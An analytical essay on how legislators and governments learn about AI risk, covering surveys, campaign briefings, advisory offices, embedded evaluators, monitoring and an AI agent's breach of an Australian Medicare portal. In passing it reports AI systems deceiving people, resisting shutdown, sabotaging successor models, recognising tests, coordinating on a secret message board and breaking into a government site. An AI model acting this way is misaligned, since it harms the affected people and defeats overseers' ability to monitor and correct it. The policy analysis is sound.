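Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report a survey of American state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked whether the social and ethical risks of AI were a major concern or wouldn't be too difficult to address, 73% chose major concern. The parties disagreed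 more about methods, with 67% of Democrats favouring formal regulation compared with 38% of Republicans.

Fewer than 2% of the legislators responded, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Staff could also answer on behalf of their office. More importantly, the survey came before ChatGPT, and its examples of AI were things like spam filters and facial recognition. A legislator who wanted to regulate facial recognition in 2021 may have no opinion about AI systems that do AI research.

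Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of legislation to increase the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Some legislators may therefore oppose helping the government understand AI better because they think it would also make the government larger.

Later polls also measure attitudes. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that about two-thirds of British MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), a pollster's press release about a survey of 301 people who work on public policy, says that 41% of the Americans and 29% of the Europeans considered AI an existential threat to humanity. That sample mixes legislators with staff, advocates and analysts, so it can't show what legislators alone believe. A legislator can also reach either opinion without knowing much about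 AI, for example by following their party or the last person who briefed them.

### What members of Congress say in public

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post apparently from around the start of 2026, used AI to study what every member of the US Congress has said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the statements, and GPT-4o scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China.

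Only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others. The parties did not clearly differ in how seriously their members took AGI, although the members most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats.

The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously and describes seven of them as concerned mainly or only about losing a race with China. Those seven, like some companies, seem to see AI's power as a reason to race.

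Technical knowledge might make legislators more concerned about AI safety. Three of the most concerned members of Congress have a technical background: Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer has studied for a master's in machine learning. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and concern about AI can also lead people to study it.

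The author checked some of the scores and found them reasonable, but acknowledges that another run could give different values. The main problem, which a better scoring method wouldn't solve, is that legislators' statements may not reflect what they believe. A senator who has said nothing about AGI may have read a lot about it, and one who speaks fluently about it may be repeating what staff wrote. A commenter who works in politics advised comparing what members say with how they vote, because a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

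*Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) describes a study of 4,209 British parliamentary statements in which AI detectors found signs of AI-written text in about 15% of the statements from 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but a well-informed statement is now weaker evidence that the politician is well informed.

### What campaigners found in Britain

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has privately met more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Its staff can give the most detailed account of what legislators know as a result, but they have a reason to emphasise ignorance that more briefings could fix.

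In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their experience was mostly limited to using ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

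Some legislators and their staff lacked basic knowledge about AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. She also quotes an American advocate who met with at least five congressional offices that wrongly thought existing whistleblower laws covered AI developers. A staffer for a member of Congress asked the same advocate for materials to help explain what a data centre is.

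Other mistakes had little to do with technology. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop the project. Someone who believes this has no reason to want a law, even if they understand neural networks well.

These are one campaigner's impressions. ControlAI didn't test the parliamentarians before or after the briefings, and those who agreed to a meeting may have been unusually curious about AI or willing to admit they knew little.

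By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons and 35% with members of the House of Lords. The rest were with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

At these briefings ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a statement. It notes that prominent scientists and heads of AI companies have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. MPs and staff who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025 ControlAI had signatures from one in three of the parliamentarians it had met, and by February 2026 it had over 100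 in total.

A signature is stronger evidence than a poll answer, because a politician has to defend it in public. But it's only weak evidence that the signatory expects a catastrophe. The first part of the statement only reports what other people have said, so someone could sign mainly because they want regulation. Signatories may also have other aims. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, says she also wants serious investment in British AI, because the country depends on American and Chinese models.

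### Whether the briefings led to action

Two members of Torchbearer Community (one writing as lgonza), a group that works with ControlAI, assessed the campaign and compared it with eight others in Britain. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and estimate that about 48.5% of politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting signed after one. They disclose that ControlAI's staff helped found Torchbearer Community and commented on a draft, so the assessment is useful for its figures but isn't an independent judgement.

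According to the assessment, the campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. That conclusion depends partly on which signatories one counts, since 32 of the 125 belonged to the devolved legislatures and roughly half of the other 93 sat in the House of Lords. The next table includes only MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed up | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
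| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a law on climate and nature | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |

By this measure ControlAI recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Matching Zero Hour is still impressive, because ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, had about three people doing this work, and asked MPs to take a public position on a danger that many had barely heard of. The other two campaigns concerned subjects that MPs had argued about for years, and the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders.

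García Martínez also says that support began to spread by itself once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced their colleagues and made signing look less risky. Grace's account of how concern spreads would predict this, but the sign-ups don't clearly show it. The campaign gained over 100 supporters in roughly its first year and at most 25 more in the next five months. In late July 2026, Ahmed still gave the total as more than 125. The most willing parliamentarians may have signed first, or ControlAI may have spent more time helping existing supporters to act.

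Some British legislators have acted on AI risk. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligent AI in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons hadn't considered it by early May.

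Sobel later introduced a private member's bill. These bills come from individual legislators rather than the government, and they very rarely become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, which would make developing superintelligent AI in Britain a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

ControlAI almost certainly caused part of this. It wrote the bill and helped write the amendment, neither of which would probably exist in its present form otherwise. The debates are harder to attribute. García Martínez herself mentions two other causes, the growing harm from deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Members of the House of Lords might have debated a moratorium anyway, perhaps a few months later.

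This record doesn't show how much the briefings changed what parliamentarians understand. ControlAI could find out by listing parliamentarians it hasn't met, briefing a randomly chosen half of them first, and giving everyone a short test a few months later. If the briefed half knew more and asked more questions about AI in Parliament, that would be good evidence that briefings work. In an experiment by Nathan Lee, American policymakers changed their views when he gave them research findings, which is a reason to expect some effect.

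The briefings have so far produced proposals but no law. They may have shortened the agreeing stage of the response lag for about a hundred people, but the government, which controls most of Parliament's time, still has to decide.

### Where legislators get advice

Few legislators will ever study AI themselves, so most depend on staff who may know little more than they do. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who says congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else. The article also mentions a June 2026 draft law on frontier models that runs to nearly 270 pages. A staff member given so little direction would struggle to judge it.

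Companies are eager to inform legislators and officials about AI. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though the larger companies also lobby on many other subjects. In Britain, lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one.

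Ministers have good reason to meet companies, whose staff often know the most about frontier models. But a company's advice tends to favour its business. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but isn't a neutral adviser on chip export rules because it earns its money by selling chips.

Fellowships such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship also place technical specialists in Congress, and Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff. Critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, considers them useful on the whole but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

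Congress used to have an office that explained complex technologies to its members, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Committee heads asked for studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office also gave quick answers when a full study wasn't necessary. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress closed it in 1995 as part of a Republican push for smaller government.

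The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. The four companies above spent more than that on lobbying last year. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the office, thinks a comparable one would now cost closer to $100 million.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team that partly fills the old office's role. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but doesn't think it fully replaces the old office.

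Germany's parliament kept its own advisory office and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. That was quick for a parliamentary study, but if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples in six. An advisory office for frontier AI would therefore need to update its work often, and a long report every few years would be of limited use.

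Britain has put much of its expertise in the AI Security Institute. The government exempted the institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for specialists. Its staff can test a frontier model themselves, which almost no legislature's staff could do. But the institute belongs to a government department and mainly serves ministers, so a backbench MP who doubts the government's policy may have nobody comparable to ask.

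Legislators of different parties may also need an adviser they both trust. Jacobson and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific questions about AI, while Republicans gave much more weight to private companies. Jacobson and colleagues also compare two Colorado laws. In 2021 no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican support. The bills differed in other ways, so the academics may not be the reason for that support.

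### The roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives met executives, academics and policy advocates to discuss AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) shows how widely the members' concerns varied. One asked about fake pornographic images, and another worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. A third feared that an AI system might refuse to let the American military use lethal force because it considered doing so immoral. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared one company's automated factory to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

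The members were aware of the larger dangers. Many were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had recently said was too good at hacking to release widely. Eli Crane, another Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security.

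Crane asked the right kind of question, but he had little way to judge a short answer from one adviser. He needed someone to explain why Atkinson was confident, who disagreed with him, and what evidence might settle the matter. An office that works for Congress could do this after a meeting.

The Democrat Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. More briefings probably wouldn't help with that, though they could help with Crane's problem.

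Campaigners still offer such briefings. By May 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. In Canada, one employee had met 100 lawmakers in a similar period, and lgonza and their co-author credit this work with several hearings on superintelligent AI. These briefings reach busy legislators who would never read a technical report, but the group giving them has already decided what the law should be.

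### How much a legislator needs to know

Legislators vote on medicines and nuclear power stations without being pharmacists or engineers. They can do the same with AI if they have good advisers and can recognise them.

Legislators who can't tell independent advisers from those with a commercial interest can miss many real dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent adviser recognises 80% of real dangers, while an adviser with a commercial interest always says the danger is exaggerated. A legislator who can tell them apart will follow the independent adviser and recognise 80% of real dangers. One who hears from both and picks at random which to believe will recognise 40%. If nine out of ten advisers have a commercial interest, roughly the ratio at Britain's technology department, a legislator who picks at random will recognise 8%.

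This is unfair to companies, some of which have warned about their own products, and an independent adviser may also raise false alarms. But it means a country can have excellent experts and still benefit little from them. To choose advisers well, a legislator mostly needs to know who pays them, whether other specialists agree with them, and what evidence would convince them they were wrong, and politicians routinely judge people this way.

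Legislators and officials also need enough background to recognise when a question is worth asking. The parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop dangerous projects wouldn't have asked an adviser whether they would. Someone who thinks engineers program everything an AI system does wouldn't ask whether bad behaviour can be removed, because they would assume engineers could remove it. A few hours of teaching could correct such mistakes, ideally before a crisis.

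Some legislators need to understand AI much better than others. Sponsors of AI bills have to understand what each requirement would do, and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Most other members follow colleagues they trust. Teaching the twenty or thirty sponsors and chairs could therefore do more good than giving every legislator a short briefing.

A legislature can also leave technical details to an agency, but then the agency's officials have to understand them. In the Medicare case, Services Australia dealt with the weakness quickly but saw no regulatory implications. Officials who are good at computer security may not know what an incident implies about future AI systems, and a minister who knows little about AI will have trouble noticing that they don't.

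Even a well-informed legislator needs to know what action to take. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say that he or she could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". ControlAI then began to suggest specific steps much earlier in its briefings. An adviser who explains a danger without proposing a measure may help legislators interpret it and agree on it, but they will still be unable to decide what to do.

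Legislators also need a supply of good advice, and Congress could pay for much more of it. Kosar points out that Congress's whole budget is tiny compared with the rest of government spending. He thinks few members are willing to ask for more money because voters already believe Congress has too many staff, so even a member who knows exactly what expertise is missing can have a political reason not to fund it.

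## Which capacities proponents consider most decisive

Proponents of better civilizational epistemics differ on where to start shortening the lag in responding to AI risks. Some want to see what AI companies are doing. Others want people in power to believe what researchers already know, or want AI tools that help everyone think faster. Better advice for legislators is another way to shorten the lag, but many proponents would not start there.

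| Capacity | Stage it mainly shortens | How soon it could work | Who must consent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties for AI companies | Noticing | One to two years, if it takes a new law | A legislature | Companies can report only what they have found |
| Whistleblower protection | Noticing | One to two years, if it takes a new law | A legislature | Somebody has to risk their career |
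| Outside evaluators inside companies | Noticing and interpreting | One or two months | The company | The company controls their access |
| Government monitoring | Noticing and interpreting | Months for a pilot, years for a full agency | One government | It misses unreleased models unless officials have access to them |
| Forecasting | Noticing | Now | Nobody | Nobody can yet check forecasts of rare disasters |
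| Shared scientific assessment | Interpreting and agreeing | About a year per report | Many governments | Reports go out of date quickly |
| Common knowledge among deciders | Agreeing | A year or more per country | The deciders themselves | People who believe in a danger may still not act |
| AI tools for reasoning | Noticing and interpreting | Now for searching and checking, unknown for strategy | Nobody to build them, but institutions must adopt them | Leaders can ignore their advice |

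The times are rough judgements, based on how long similar laws, campaigns and agreements have taken.

### Seeing inside AI companies

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they should step in before anyone develops AI that can automate AI research. To do that, they need to know how close companies are. At a minimum, the paper calls for companies to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stockpiles of hardware. A company needs chips before it can train a large model, so a growing stockpile can be a warning sign before there is any model to test. The paper also acknowledges that tests often fail to capture important abilities, so a government could receive every report on time and still misjudge the danger.

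Disclosure duties work badly if managers want to hide something, so the paper also calls for whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It might not protect an engineer on another team who saw agents using a secret message board.

Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, describes a dispute at OpenAI over this kind of contact with outsiders. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now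 afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear could stop employees from telling outsiders about the next warning sign. A law that clearly defined which outsiders employees may talk to, and about what, could reduce that fear.

Outside evaluators could learn about problems without anyone having to break ranks. Until recently, they often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough:

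- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the model that will replace it.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A tester can't learn this from the model alone.
- Models may recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo Research adds that testing finished models couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from a much earlier stage of development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is sound whoever does the evaluating.

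Anthropic invites evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. No law on frontier AI has come close to that speed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. A company that volunteers access can decide how much to give and can later withdraw it.

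Evaluators' independence is also a problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason not to upset a partner. Non-profit evaluators avoid this conflict if they cover their own costs, but then they have to raise the money elsewhere.

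Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public. For example, a company might claim that an automatic monitor reads every action its agents take. An evaluator could look for agents that the monitor misses, and the result would tell the public much more than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously.

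### Monitoring by governments

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they gathered information about it slowly and irregularly, mainly by convening experts. They wanted governments to monitor AI development themselves and do so continuously, as they do with inflation.

Proponents distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials can see changes. The 2018 Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large disparities. Both were occasional audits, and continuous monitoring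 could also have shown officials whether each new version was better or worse.

Governments could also compare trends. If AI's ability to attack computer systems were improving faster than its ability to defend them, a government could spend more on defence before the attacks began. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested tracking the computing power and data that go into AI research, since these may give earlier warning than test scores. They proposed starting with small pilot projects, which one government can run without anyone else's agreement.

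They predicted that if governments did none of this, companies would exploit the gap to release harmful systems, politicians would be caught by surprise and pass hurried laws, and private interests would pay for their own measurement schemes. The second prediction fits the European Union's experience, since legislators added most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The third has partly come true, because AI companies now choose many of their own evaluators and pay some of them.

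Governments have built some of this capacity since 2021. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, the European Commission has an AI Office that oversees the rules for general-purpose models, and Australia opened its own AI Safety Institute in early 2026. These bodies go beyond the 2021 proposal, in which Whittlestone and Clark deliberately limited governments to analysing products anyone could buy and research anyone could read, without privileged access to companies. That limit was reasonable when the most worrying systems were commercial products such as facial recognition, but under it governments would have missed the models that broke into other organisations in 2026, because the companies were still training or testing them.

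### Forecasts and shared assessments

A good forecast can help a government prepare for a danger that doesn't exist yet, which access to today's models can't do alone. Forecasting also doesn't require anyone's consent, and AI has made it cheap. Forethought hopes that AI forecasters with strong records could also help rivals form the same expectations, because each could trust the forecaster without trusting the other. This would also shorten the time they take to agree. But the good records so far come from forecasting ordinary events a few months ahead, and rivals would need to trust forecasts about unprecedented events.

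Proponents of shared scientific assessment want governments to work from the same description of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues already try to provide one in their international reports. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and must summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The United States voted against the members' appointment in February 2026.

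The UN panel's advantage is its legitimacy. A government that distrusts a report from an American company or a British institute may accept one from scientists approved by most of the world's countries. If the panel's reports become the usual starting point for negotiations, each government will also know what the others have been told, which is a step towards common knowledge. American opposition weakens this advantage a lot, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

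The model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It published its first report in 1990, two years after its creation, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. But global emissions kept rising for decades. A shared assessment may therefore help governments agree fairly quickly without leading them to do much about the problem.

AI also changes much faster than the climate. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports. An annual report can still explain slower-moving subjects well, such as how AI affects jobs or which safety methods have stood up to testing. Governments would need short updates between reports for news of dangerous new abilities.

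### Shared belief and better tools

ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians, puts common knowledge first. García Martínez describes this as a deliberate bet that a problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can address it. This is why the campaign asks legislators to sign a public statement in addition to briefing them privately. Other legislators can then see that a colleague takes the danger seriously.

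She considers research a necessary first step but says it seldom gets the message out by itself, because busy legislators don't search the web for technical papers. She also quotes an advocate who estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every person promoting specific policies. The advocate thinks the ratio should be reversed, because the core problem is AI companies' bad incentives, which only policy can fix. So a person can believe incentives are the core problem and still put common knowledge first, if the knowledge is for the legislators who could change those incentives.

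The approach depends on the consent of the people it tries to persuade, and others are trying to persuade them too. The same advocate counts a total of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though they also work on subjects other than AI. Shared beliefs can also be mistaken, in which case they only speed up the wrong response.

Forethought's researchers rank AI tools near the top because a small team can build one without persuading anybody in power. Some of the tools they propose would help rivals reach agreements, not just reason better. Forethought warns that these could also help a small group gain power over everyone else. For instance, a tool that lets people make binding commitments could make an extortionist's threats more credible. Tools that only check facts or search records are safer to build early.

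### What to build first

People who put visibility first argue that reasoning doesn't help without data. Forecasters, legislators and AI advisers would all have misjudged the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had never disclosed its role.

People who put shared belief first answer that plenty of data already exist but nobody acts on them. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA still don't have to screen orders, and more transparency from AI companies wouldn't change that.

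People who put tools first think both answers assume that society can keep working at its present speed. If AI progress speeds up a lot, officials may have the data and believe the warnings but still take too long to work out what to do. On this view, only AI could help them keep up. Tools can speed up the analysis before a meeting, but they don't remove the delays from fixed schedules that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, so the meeting may still be three weeks away.

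These arguments are partly about numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that outsiders see 20% of important warning signs, experts interpret 80% of those correctly, and deciders believe half of the correct interpretations. Deciders would then form correct beliefs about 8% of the warning signs (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5). Raising the share that outsiders see by 20 percentage points would double this to 16%. The same increase would raise it to only about 11% if applied to belief, and to 10% if applied to interpretation.

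Now suppose that outsiders already see 80% of the signs but decision-makers believe only 20% of the correct interpretations. The starting figure is about 13%. Adding 20 points to visibility raises it to 16%, while adding them to belief raises it to about 26%. The two sides can therefore agree on the reasoning but prioritize different capacities because they disagree about which number is lowest.

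The numbers also vary by risk. Outsiders probably see few of the signs that a company might lose control of an unreleased model, so improving visibility should come first for that risk. For misuse that specialists already understand, it makes more sense to start with belief, or with the later stages of deciding on a response and carrying it out.

How long each capacity takes to build also matters. If a disclosure law takes two years and an office can adopt a search tool in two months, a government that wants both by the same date should start with the law, even if it thinks the tool is more important.

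### Testing the capacities on the Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal has an unusually complete timeline, thanks to the documents described by Information Age. In Australian dates, 96 days passed between the breach on 19 June and the public announcement on 23 September. The next table breaks down those 96 days and estimates the most days a particular measure could have saved.

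| Interval | Days | What could have shortened it | Most it could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | 54 | Automatic monitoring of agents' actions | About 53 days |
| From the record to the email on 10 September | 29 | A duty to tell the victim within three days | 26 days |
| From the email to the portal going offline on 15 September | 5 | A contact point with staff always on duty | About 4 days |
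| From then until the prime minister's office heard on 19 September | 4 | A rule about whom an agency must tell | About 4 days |
| From then until the public announcement | 4 | A deadline for telling the public | About 4 days |

Better visibility into the company would have saved the most time, and the largest part of that saving would have come from OpenAI monitoring its own agents. Its records contained the evidence from the first day, but nobody had looked. A monitor that read agents' actions and alerted staff within a day could have saved about 53 days. This monitoring would also rely on AI tools, since no human team could read billions of runs. If OpenAI had also had a duty to give notice within three days, Services Australia could have been told after about four days instead of 83.

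The duty alone would have saved at most 26 days, and only if it covered incidents that did little damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Pearlman reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

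The boundary between the first two intervals is uncertain because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier. If it did, monitoring would have saved less time and a notification duty would have saved more.

Whistleblower protection could have saved at most the same 29 days, since nobody could report the breach before discovering it. In practice it would probably have saved none, because an employee would have had to risk their job over what looked like a minor incident the company was still investigating. Embedded evaluators couldn't have read billions of runs either. But they might have asked before June whether anyone was monitoring research agents, and a good answer could have saved more time than reading transcripts.

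Several capacities would not have directly saved any days. Monitoring of commercial products, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed it, wouldn't have covered an experimental model. A forecaster might have predicted that an agent would break into a government website, but wouldn't have known that this break-in had happened. An annual UN report would have come too late, and more common knowledge among legislators wouldn't have prompted Services Australia to check its portal. These capacities might still have helped indirectly, if an earlier forecast or a worried parliament had led OpenAI to monitor its agents sooner.

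The Australian government caused a little of the delay in telling the public, perhaps deliberately. According to Information Age, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Officials may have had good reasons, such as checking for further damage. But a duty to tell the government doesn't guarantee that anyone else will find out.

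In this case the notification duty depends on detection, but one case can't show which capacity matters most in general. People studied this case because its delay was scandalous, so it probably exaggerates how slow notification usually is. It also doesn't test the agreeing stage, because it involved little damage and the government agreed almost immediately that something was wrong once the public knew. The value of saving 53 days also varies, from enormous if an attacker is about to exploit the same weakness to almost nothing if nobody else finds it.

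Faster notification might even have weakened the political response. If OpenAI had emailed on 20 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the agency might have fixed the portal, rated the impact "low" and told few people. Much of the anger in September was about the delay.

Australia has concluded that visibility should come first. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. The plan may still change. The underlying recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require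 AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline.

The checks will also require people who can do them. The government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess the models, but the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this were in the plan.
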